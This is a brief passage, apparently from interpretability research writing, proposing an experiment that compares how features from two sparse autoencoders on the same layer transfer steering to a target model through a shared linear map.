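A transfer experiment could measure this dependence by taking two SAEs on the same source layer, finding each one's feature for the same concept, and applying the same linear map to both features. If both steer the source model equally well but only one steers the target, the difference must come from the directions the two SAEs learned, since the models and the map are the same.
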